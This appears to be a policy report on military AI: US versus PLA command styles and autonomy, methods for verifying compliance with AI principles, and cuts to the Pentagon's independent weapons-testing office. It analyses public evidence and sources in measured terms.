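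American military writers imagine junior leaders using AI. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) describe an infantry company in 2028 whose commander analyzes data from satellites, small drones and predictive terrain models while the company moves. The scenario fits the argument, but Jensen and Kwon are describing what they want, not equipment the army has bought.

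The same technology could also shift decisions to senior commanders. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense field reports for senior leaders and to send concise guidance back down. A general with such a system would know more about each company and might be tempted to direct it. Moltke warned that commanders who keep intervening take over other people's work until they have more than they can do.

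### From delegating to people to delegating to machines

A commander who is used to letting a captain hold a bridge for hours without reporting back might find it natural to send a drone into a valley with as little supervision. The limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09 even look a little like a commander's intent.

The comparison between the captain and a drone is limited because the manual bases trust on character and shared experience as well as competence. Testers can measure how often a drone finds tanks, but they cannot make it care about the mission. The captain also knows the purpose of the order. If that purpose is to keep enemy tanks from crossing a bridge, and the bridge collapses, the captain can call off the ambush, while a drone ordered to hunt tanks will keep hunting them.

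American officials did not sound eager to delegate to machines as they do to people. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) quotes Ashton Carter, who signed the first version of the directive, as saying that the US military would "never" pursue "true autonomy". General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unreasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. If a habit of delegating to people easily carried over to machines, one would expect leaders trained in mission command to be eager for autonomy.

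American policy has since become more favorable to autonomy. Competition with China and jamming could explain that change at least as well as mission command.

### An unpredictable machine as a political danger

The Party can judge and discipline officers by reading their files, blocking promotions, or requiring self-criticism in front of colleagues, but these methods do not work on software. If the Party cannot predict what an armed machine will do, its commissars cannot supervise it. A drone that attacked without orders might start a war that the leadership did not want. On this argument, Party control increases the demand for AI that people can predict and stop.

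The reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. PLA writers usually defend human command on other grounds, such as responsibility, and the articles Metcalf studied did not discuss the Party's role. Mayer expects that Chinese AI will have to pass tests of political reliability, which might mean filtering its training data or answers, but presents this as an inference.

Wortzel comes closest to the argument when he predicts that automation and the commissar system will conflict. The conflict he has in mind, however, is between the party system and officers who would prefer mission command, and he does not report that commissars fear machines.

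Some evidence points the other way. In Kania's 2025 account, PLA writers were relatively pragmatic about keeping people "in the loop". They looked for whatever arrangement would give a military advantage and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. If political danger had been their main concern, they would probably have been stricter.

### Machines as a substitute for distrusted officers

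The same distrust could also make leaders want more automation. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, predicted that authoritarian regimes that see people as "weaknesses in the machine" would gravitate toward full automation. Kania suggested in a 2017 paper that the PLA might see AI as more reliable because it lacks trust in its personnel, but called the analysis "somewhat speculative".

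The control that leaders want over AI depends on whether they doubt their officers' competence or their loyalty. If they think a captain is incompetent, they can supply software that recommends a plan and let the captain decide. Advice won't help with a captain they think is disloyal, so they need a machine that the captain cannot redirect. The five incapables are about competence, so they support the case for advice much better than the case for machines that bypass officers.

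PLA projects also fit the competence version. According to Kania's 2017 paper, PLA writers expected AI to compensate for commanders' physical and psychological shortcomings. By December 2015, a team at the National University of Defense Technology had reportedly delivered a new command system to some units, at least for experiments. Admirers said the team's work gave commanders an "external brain", which would still need a commander to use it.

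There is less evidence that leaders want machines because they doubt their officers' loyalty. The PLA responded to the five incapables partly by training people, which would make little sense if it planned to replace them. Its writers are also wary of software. In 2022, PLA Daily warned of a "cocoon room effect", in which algorithms feed a commander more and more of the same kind of information until the commander loses touch with the battlefield.

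Centralized decision-making may also inhibit the PLA's use of AI decision-support systems, as Bresnick wrote for CEPA, a Washington policy institute. Fast software is little help to a battalion commander who must consult a political officer and a superior before acting on its recommendation. Leaders could respond by delegating more authority to the battalion or by moving the software to headquarters. Kania warned in 2017 that AI could make the PLA's micromanagement worse.

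A machine that obeys only central command is also vulnerable to an enemy who takes over or deceives that command. Wortzel notes that automated decision systems are vulnerable to cyberattack and electronic attack. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that AI will be hard to integrate and might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If an attacker changes one central setting, every captain's drone may start attacking tractors at the same time, and no captain will be able to stop them.

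A military can fear unpredictable machines and also distrust its own officers. A Party leader might trust a doubtful officer more than an unpredictable machine but less than a predictable one. In that case, better testing would strengthen the case for automation. The PLA might keep people in charge while AI is unreliable and remove some of them once it improves.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different designs for the captain's drone:

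| Argument | Who holds the off switch | Who may change the settings | What happens when communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior leaders need tools they can override | The captain | The captain, within tested limits | If the link to headquarters fails, the captain keeps using the drone |
| Armies that delegate to people will delegate to machines | Whoever launches the drone, perhaps only until launch | The commander, who sets the aim and limits beforehand | If the drone loses its link, it continues within those limits |
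| Unpredictable machines are a political danger | Several levels, including headquarters | Headquarters, with political officers' approval | The drone stops or returns |
| Leaders prefer machines to distrusted officers | Headquarters, but not the captain | Headquarters only | The drone carries out its last order from headquarters, and the captain cannot redirect it |

American rules give some support to the prediction about junior leaders and the off switch, because operators of supervised weapons must be able to end an engagement. For other weapons, the human judgment standard is too flexible to confirm or refute the prediction. No known public PLA rule assigns the off switch to a particular level of command.

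The prediction about settings fits the American case less well. A commander can limit a drone's time and area, but substantial changes to its algorithms require new senior reviews. This makes technical sense, because a drone with 10 settings and three options for each would have 59,049 possible versions, too many to test. Any army that takes testing seriously will want to lock most of the settings, whatever its style of command, so locked settings are weak evidence that leaders distrust their captains.

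American rules let an approved autonomous weapon keep operating within its limits when communications fail, as expected from the argument about delegation. In 2021, China called for people to be able to halt weapons at any time. That fits the prediction that a drone should stop when it loses its link, but China was advising all countries, not setting a rule for the PLA.

Wang Changqing, who worked for a Chinese state missile maker, said that future cruise missiles would let commanders choose between controlling them in real time and a "fire-and-forget mode", according to Kania's 2017 paper. A military that insisted on being able to stop every weapon would not want the second mode. Wang was describing future products, not PLA policy, but his remark suggests that military usefulness can outweigh a preference for constant control.

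A drone that continues its attack after being jammed could come from either style of command. An American commander might have delegated the attack to it, a Chinese headquarters might have wanted it to ignore a local officer, or either army might have wanted a drone that works when jammed. Whether a local officer with a radio link to the drone, but none to headquarters, can call off the attack would reveal more about the style of command.

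The evidence best supports two modest claims, that American doctrine favors some local control over AI and that doubts about commanders' competence give the PLA a reason to want AI advice. It does not establish that Party control makes the PLA insist on an off switch, or that the Party wants machines its own officers cannot stop. The type of weapon may matter more than the style of command. An army with months to plan a campaign can consult both a captain and a commissar, but there is no time to consult either when a gun has seconds to shoot down a missile.

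## How can an outsider tell whether a military follows its published principles?

To tell whether a military follows its published AI principles, an outsider needs evidence of what it does. Most of that evidence is in software and test records that militaries keep secret.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

No instrument comparable to those used in nuclear arms inspections can establish whether a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

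Two identical drones can operate under different rules. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, writes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that an operator usually controls remotely. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if the armed forces agreed, engineers could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

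Militaries have a legitimate reason to keep test results secret. If an army revealed that its desert drone makes ten times as many errors in fog, its allies could judge the drone better, but its enemies would move their tanks in fog. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how fear of spying can lead a government to share less, which makes its rival more uncertain, so the rival demands more access and the fear grows. The paper is about the training of large AI models, but the problem is at least as bad for weapons.

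The principles set no minimum performance standards, so an outsider can more easily check whether a military followed a sound testing procedure than whether its systems perform well enough. For example, an outsider could check whether anyone tested a drone in fog and whether the result affected any decision.

No inspectorate exists for military AI, so outsiders have to piece together a judgment from whatever evidence they can find. Many arms control agreements have also lacked oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40% had none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

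### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and staff for testing | Whether serious testing is affordable | Whether commanders act on the results |
| Procurement documents | What a military wants to buy | What it received, tested or used |
| Published standards | What testers are supposed to measure | Whether they measure it |
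| Exercises | Whether troops practice with jamming and decoys | How much the organizers staged |
| Incident reports | How a particular system failed | How often such systems fail |
| Programs delayed or canceled after failed tests | That a test result changed a decision | Failures that nobody announced |
| Audits and legislative reports | Whether officials did the required work | What happens in programs the auditors cannot discuss |
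| Behavior in war | How weapons perform against a real enemy | Whether a person or the software chose a target |

An outsider can learn little from a test office's budget or staffing without knowing how many systems need testing. If the office grows from 100 to 150 people while the military goes from 10 AI projects to 50, the office has three people per project instead of ten.

Procurement documents can be revealing because a buyer has to tell suppliers what it wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities. But the collection includes no classified documents or requests for major weapons, and the documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them. Most of the requests had small budgets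 and short schedules, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. A request that sets a reliability standard for a prototype shows that the buyer considered reliability, but the supplier may never have met the standard.

Audits are often better evidence than a military's own statements because auditors can demand records and have less reason to flatter the military. They can also reveal what isn't being measured. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025, GAO recommended that the Defense Department develop a framework for measuring progress on its joint command system. Bills are weaker evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons, which suggests that at least one legislator finds the current rules inadequate, but it does not show how the armed forces behave.

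Combat is the most realistic test of a weapon, but it can leave poor evidence. In June 2026 a report claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their radio link, chosen their own targets and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a Ukrainian drone developer. Ukraine has not confirmed it, and official Ukrainian policy prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. If the report is true, Ukraine's practice departed from its policy about two years before the public heard of it. A false report may also be hard to disprove, because drones without a data link can leave no operator logs or video.

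The cause of a strike may remain uncertain even after heavy investigation. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was old data. The Maven Smart System, an AI-based intelligence platform that the Defense Department uses, still classified the school as a military compound. If so, the missile hit the target its users had chosen, and examining its wreckage could not have revealed the mistake.

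### Cheap and costly signals

Some evidence is worth more because it would be expensive to fake. International relations scholars call an action a costly signal if the sender pays a price for it, or would pay one for breaking the promise behind it. A brief from CSET applies four kinds to AI. The military examples here are partly adapted:

- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as endorsing the American-led Political Declaration
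- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building a test range
- **Installment costs:** continuing to pay, for example by submitting to an audit every year
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that can later repay the cost, such as software whose reasoning testers can follow, which helps them find faults

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested all four in experiments. Each could make a promise more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs could do so when the cost was low.

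A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether a signal is easy or hard to send. Of 200 imaginary militaries, 100 follow their principles and 100 do not. An outsider who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it follows its principles at 50%.

Suppose that 100 of 200 militaries follow principles like these, and that 90% of the followers and 80% of the non-followers publish them, since publishing is easy and looks good. Then 170 militaries have published principles, and 90 of those follow them. Learning that a military has published principles therefore raises the estimated chance that it follows them only from 50% to 90/170, or 53%.

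Suppose 30% of militaries that follow their principles, and 5% of those that don't, would openly ground a system that failed its tests. Grounding is embarrassing and leaves troops without equipment, so few militaries do it without a good reason. With 100 militaries in each group, 30 of the 35 that ground a system would be followers, so seeing a military do this raises the estimated chance that it follows its principles from 50% to 86%.

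The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups. Followers are six times as likely as non-followers to ground a failed system, but only 1.125 times as likely to publish principles. The result also depends heavily on the guess that 5% of non-followers would ground a failed system. A military that ignores its principles might still ground a drone that keeps damaging its own equipment. If the figure is 20%, the estimate rises only to 60%.

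Signals also go out of date when a government's intentions change, because new people take office or the same people change their minds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as one of the obstacles to the United States reassuring rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One defense secretary's decision to ground a weapon is therefore weak evidence of what the next secretary will do.

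### Why open societies can look worse

Outsiders hear about a failure only if someone discloses it. Suppose one military has 10 serious AI failures in a year and discloses eight, while another has 40 and discloses two. Anyone who counts news reports would conclude that the first military had four times as many failures as the second, although it had only a quarter as many.

Silence is also weaker evidence when a military is secretive. In the invented example, 70% of followers and 95% of non-followers would not openly ground a system, so silence lowers the estimated chance that a military is a follower from 50% to 42%. If only 3% of followers and 0.5% of non-followers in a secretive country would openly ground one, an announcement would still raise the estimate to 86%, but silence would lower it only to 49%.

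Scrutiny can produce criticism even when a military's practice has not become worse. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A country that allows no such hearings does not necessarily have slower or safer targeting.

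But open societies also keep secrets. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the reasons for concern about human control of military AI in Britain. A military can also disclose a failure without fixing it. An army that reports its drone's attacks on tractors but keeps using the drone unchanged is transparent, but it is not following its principles.

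### Checking an attack afterward

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centers, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A drone's computer is far smaller and easier to hide. ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. ICRAC would instead check afterward whether a person controlled a particular attack.

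In the version that Altmann describes, the military would keep its own records, and a treaty organization would hold codes that reveal any later changes to them:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw and did, and who was in command. The weapon records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
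3. The console sends its hash to the weapon over the radio link. If the weapon has stored that hash, the link was working.
4. The treaty organization collects the hashes but not the records.
5. Months later, it asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them.

The delay protects military secrets, but it would make the method less useful in a crisis. If a patrol boat sank a neutral ship by mistake, the governments involved might have only hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The boat's owner could release the record early, and the stored hash would show that nobody had altered the record since the hash was made.

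A hash cannot prove that the original record was true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an AI system's own log to an aircraft crew's logbook. Investigators trust a flight recorder more because the manufacturer seals it and someone other than the airline opens it. A weapon would need a similar recorder, such as a chip that the weapon's owner did not design.

Altmann's scheme also checks a stricter rule than the American one. An autonomous weapon that attacked without a radio link would fail the check, even if it had passed the senior reviews and complied with Directive 3000.09. The record also wouldn't show whether an operator who approved a target had enough time to think about it. For reliability, a military could hash its test reports before fielding a weapon and release them years later. That would show that nobody had rewritten the reports, but not that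 the tests were good.

Investigators can also look for signs of autonomy without the owner's help. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for hundreds of drones adapting to events together. Wreckage may contain flight logs, although sophisticated drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn treats the absence of a specialized AI chip as strong evidence against autonomy, but this seems too confident, since Israel's Harpy was attacking radars autonomously long before such chips were common.

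### Inspections and shared tests

Visits to test sites could show whether a military has the people and equipment to do what it says. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose routine inspections of places where forces develop, test and store remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. An inspector who saw jammers, decoys and fog machines at a range would know that realistic tests were possible there, without seeing how any weapon had performed.

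Large-scale inspection is feasible when governments want it. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Their main example is data centers, but access would probably help less with weapons whose software can change overnight.

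Tamper-resistant chips might eventually replace some inspections. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that such a chip could prove that a drone requires a human in the loop without revealing the rest of its software, though they call the idea speculative. Someone would have to translate "human in the loop" into a rule that a chip can check, and the owner might swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out.

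Rivals could also test their systems at a shared range and reveal only whether each one passed. They might start with a task that both want the other side to do well, such as recognizing a coast guard ship. But even pass-or-fail results can leak secrets if the tests are repeated. If a boat's software passes when visibility is 500 meters, fails at 200 and passes at 350, a rival learns roughly how much fog it needs to hide in. Daley therefore wants designers to measure what repeated checks reveal, and to let the inspected side see what the inspectors collected. The owner could also bring better software to the range than it installs in its fleet, so the tests would need to be combined with a way to check that the versions match.

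Daley cites a precedent for technical cooperation before political agreement. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for another 20-year program, so Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing, perhaps unofficial at first.

No method will remove all doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. *AI Verification* (2021), a CSET report, quotes a more practical standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, which is to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, governments don't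 need to find every untested drone, but they would want to know if a rival was about to field thousands.

### A checklist for any military

1. What did the military promise, when, and is the promise still in force?
2. Does someone outside the program test the system, with enough staff for the number of systems?
3. Do the tests include bad weather, jamming, decoys and lost communications, and do testers repeat them after software updates?
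4. Has a failed test ever delayed, changed or stopped a weapon?
5. Can anyone outside the chain of command see the records and publish criticism?
6. After a failure in use, did the military investigate and fix the cause?
7. Would a military that ignored its principles have done the same things?
8. If there is no evidence of failures, would an outsider have heard about them?

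## Do the United States and NATO follow their principles?

The United States only partly follows its principles. The Defense Department has detailed rules for testing AI, and its testers still find faults in weapons. But since May 2025 the department has cut most of the staff who check those tests independently, and in 2026 it took their public reports off its website. The principles do not define what counts as passing a test, so such cuts can weaken the evidence that a weapon is reliable without clearly breaking a rule. NATO publishes too little about its systems for outsiders to judge them well.

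### The cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in the Vietnam War. The office approves the armed services' plans for operational tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether each weapon works in realistic conditions. It is independent of the officials who buy the weapons.

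On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and stop any work that the law did not require. He had concluded that it was slowing the delivery of the best weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025); 45 (January 2026) |
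| Programs under the office's oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual funding | $336.1 million (fiscal 2026, enacted) | $112.4 million (fiscal 2027, requested) |

The starting figure of 126 posts comes from Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cuts, possibly because it leaves out units that the office abolished, but it gives the same later figures of 30 and 45. Before the cuts, the office had about two programs for each civilian post. With 173 programs, it would have nearly six per post at the low of 30 posts and just under four at the later level of 45.

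The cuts explain only part of the fall in the number of programs. The office also removed some because it decided they no longer needed oversight, because testing was complete, or because the department had canceled or merged them.

GAO found that the reorganization had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the remaining programs. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Staff in a shrinking office have an interest in reporting such problems, but other GAO findings support their account. The office lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and it has less secure space for classified work. GAO identified a risk but reported no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

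Two of the changes that Defense News describes could matter especially for AI. The office abolished its directorate for emerging technologies, although it built up new units for cyber and space. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for buying weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The office might never oversee an autonomous drone that began as a quick prototype, though Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing.

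The proposed two-thirds cut is spread unevenly across three budget lines. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the largest reduction is in live-fire testing, which checks how weapons and vehicles withstand real munitions. Its funding would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. Funding for operational testing, which is more relevant to AI, would fall by a third, from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. Funding for test activities and analyses would drop from $76.5 million to nothing, though the department may plan to pay for some of that work elsewhere.

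The department wants to spend much more on developing the weapons that need testing. It has requested a total of $343.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, up from $210.4 billion. The office's share would fall from about $1.60 to about 33 cents of every $1,000.

Congress has resisted. It gave the office almost as much money for fiscal 2026 as the office had spent the year before, and passed a law requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Lawmakers also demanded a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and still had not delivered the report by May 2026.

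### What the testers found

The office still does critical work. In fiscal 2025, which ended four months after Hegseth's order, it rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It commonly approved other plans with conditions, often because the tests did not cover enough environments, such as the arctic or the tropics, a gap that would leave the desert drone untested in snow.

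The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. This was similar to the previous nine years. The weapons themselves did worse than usual on two measures out of three:

| The office judged the weapon | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: it can carry out its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable: among other things, it is reliable, available and safe | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
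| Survivable: it withstands attacks, including cyberattacks | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These samples are small. If the true rate of effective weapons had stayed at 53%, a result of four or fewer out of 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. The suitability result is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that low only about one time in 17. But the office tests different weapons each year, and a more difficult set could explain the difference. Many of the weapons were also in development long before the cuts, so the figures don't measure the cuts' effect.

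The figures cover equipment of all kinds, from trucks to missiles, without showing how AI-enabled equipment performed. But they are evidence that the department sometimes puts equipment into use before it knows how well it works. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, the office lacked enough data from early fielding and early tests for a full assessment.

Outsiders may not get such figures again. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter of 12 August from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the department argued that the cuts to the office would save money, but that is not a reason to hide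 existing reports. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant it to be public. Without the reports, outsiders can conclude much less from hearing of no failed tests.

### The department's rules for testing AI

The department has written rules for AI that are more specific than its five principles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense (2026) has also posted a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, dated September 2025. Some of its staff were therefore still working on how to test autonomy after the cuts.

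In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense's developmental testing office acknowledges that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI systems. A manual alone cannot solve this problem, and specialists who could solve it are among the people a testing office most needs to keep.

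In December 2025, GAO compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. It found that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices and made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Eight months later, the department had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

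GAO's October 2026 audit of Responsible AI dealt more directly with the principles. According to NPR's report on the audit, the Pentagon does not always follow its guidelines. The guidelines are not formal instructions, so officials who neglect them may face no consequences.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Defense Department's best-known use of AI in targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies. It combines data from many sources and helps staff find and track possible targets. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the war with Iran. He said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

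Just Security cites the war as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. The 2020 principles apply to such software, but the directive's senior reviews probably do not.

The strike on the school in Minab is the most serious known case that may involve an error in such a system. According to the Military Times investigation, it probably resulted from old data in Maven. If that finding is right, the failure lay in the data and the checks on it. Neither a stop button nor an accurate missile could have prevented it, because the people involved believed the target was legitimate and so had no reason to stop the attack. The traceable principle requires data sources that people can audit, but an audit can prevent such a strike only if someone checks the entry beforehand.

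The public evidence does not show whether software proposed the school as a target, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a slower process with the same data would have caught the mistake. An old database entry is not necessarily an AI error, because a person may have written it and the software may only have displayed it. One strike also cannot show how often Maven is wrong. That would require knowing how many targets it helped to produce and how many mistakes there were, and comparing the results with what analysts achieve without it.

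The benefit of human review depends on its quality. Suppose a system holds 5,000 possible targets and 100 of the entries (2%) are out of date. If reviewers catch 90 of these errors, 10 remain, but if they work so fast that they catch only half, 50 remain. Cooper's assurance would be true in both cases, because a person makes every final decision.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, its general-purpose AI model, including the limit on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a statement on 26 February that such weapons might prove critical to national defense. His objection was mainly that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the US Defense Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

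The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In the department's view, a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. The department did not claim that Claude was reliable enough.

Much of the argument was about whether the department or Anthropic should decide how Claude could be used. The department may have had no plan to put Claude in an autonomous weapon and still have objected to a company's veto. Anthropic may have been right about its model even though it also had a commercial and reputational interest in keeping its restrictions.

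Permission for any lawful use is also hard to reconcile with the reliable principle, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". "Any lawful use" is far too broad to test. The department could still comply by defining and testing each use before it deployed the model, but protecting troops and civilians from an unsuitable use would then depend on those tests rather than on the contract. A manufacturer's warning that its product is not reliable enough for a particular job would be relevant evidence in those tests.

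The dispute over Hegseth's "supply chain risk" declaration was in federal court by September 2026, and NSPM-11's rule on suppliers had turned the department's view into policy. None of this shows that the department broke its principles. Just Security reported no known offensive, fully autonomous weapons in US service, but said the department was reportedly developing armed jet skis that could eventually become such weapons.

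### A new command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star commander will lead the command and that it will have some of the powers of an armed service. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own command to contribute to the new one.

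The command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and other robots. Hegseth concluded from the war in Ukraine that success depends less on any one type of drone than on the ability to adapt. The command is supposed to connect drone users with the companies that build drones, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

The published plans contain little about testing. In Vincent's account of the one-page memo of 30 November, none of the milestones concerns test standards, test ranges or an independent evaluator. The memo defines the mission as building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

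A one-page schedule would not necessarily mention testing, and the command still has until 1 October 2027 to plan for it. But there is a conflict of interest if the same organization buys drones, uses them and judges whether they work. An independent testing office is meant to address that conflict. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would give the office new duties for autonomous weapons. In the same year, the department wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

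### Does faster fielding make weapons more reliable?

Hegseth acknowledges that speed brings risks. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Defense News reported. In other words, the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops are less likely to fight without the weapons they need.

There is also a technical case for speed. No test range can reproduce a war, and enemies change their jamming and decoys faster than a traditional weapons program can respond. If engineers hear from users every week, they can find and fix problems that the original testers did not anticipate. Suppose the desert drone's software is wrong 10% of the time in fog, and each monthly update removes a fifth of the remaining errors. After a year the error rate would be about 0.7%, while a program that spent the year perfecting its test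 plan would still be at 10%.

People outside the current administration have supported parts of this argument. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, called for testing to extend beyond buying weapons. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that testers revise their performance measures as they learn, because a system with a good technical score may not perform well in the field. It also noted that safety rules for testing could change for uncrewed systems, because failed tests of them pose a different risk to human life than failed tests of crewed ones. The testing office itself now wants to use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including early use by troops, and to build diagnostic tools into software.

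The critics mostly object to the loss of independent checks, and many would welcome faster testing. Former senior defense officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned Air & Space Forces Magazine about losing independent oversight. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

Feedback from the field also reveals some failures better than others. Users will probably notice and complain if a drone fails to find a tank, but they may record a successful strike if it attacks a tractor beyond radio range. A fault that is rare on any one mission can also be frequent across a fleet. Suppose 100 drones each fly one mission a day, with a one in 1,000 chance of an unordered engagement per mission. Testers would need about 3,000 missions without a failure to show that the risk is below that level. The fleet would complete that many in a month, but it would also carry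 out about three unordered engagements, which on a test range would have hit dummy targets.

Fielding a weapon quickly therefore does more to make it work when ordered than to stop it from acting without orders. Learning in use may be the safest approach as well as the quickest for software that plans supply routes. But the department would need to find the worst faults in a weapon that chooses its own targets before fielding it, and then keep collecting data.

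Some of the department's choices conflict with its case for speed. Rapid improvement depends on involving testers early, good data and regular feedback, but GAO found the department's policies lacking in these areas. The cuts briefly took away the testing office's access to data and left its staff with less time for each program. A stronger version of Hegseth's approach would have moved testers closer to the engineers and troops, and kept enough of them to do the work.

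### NATO's purchase of Maven

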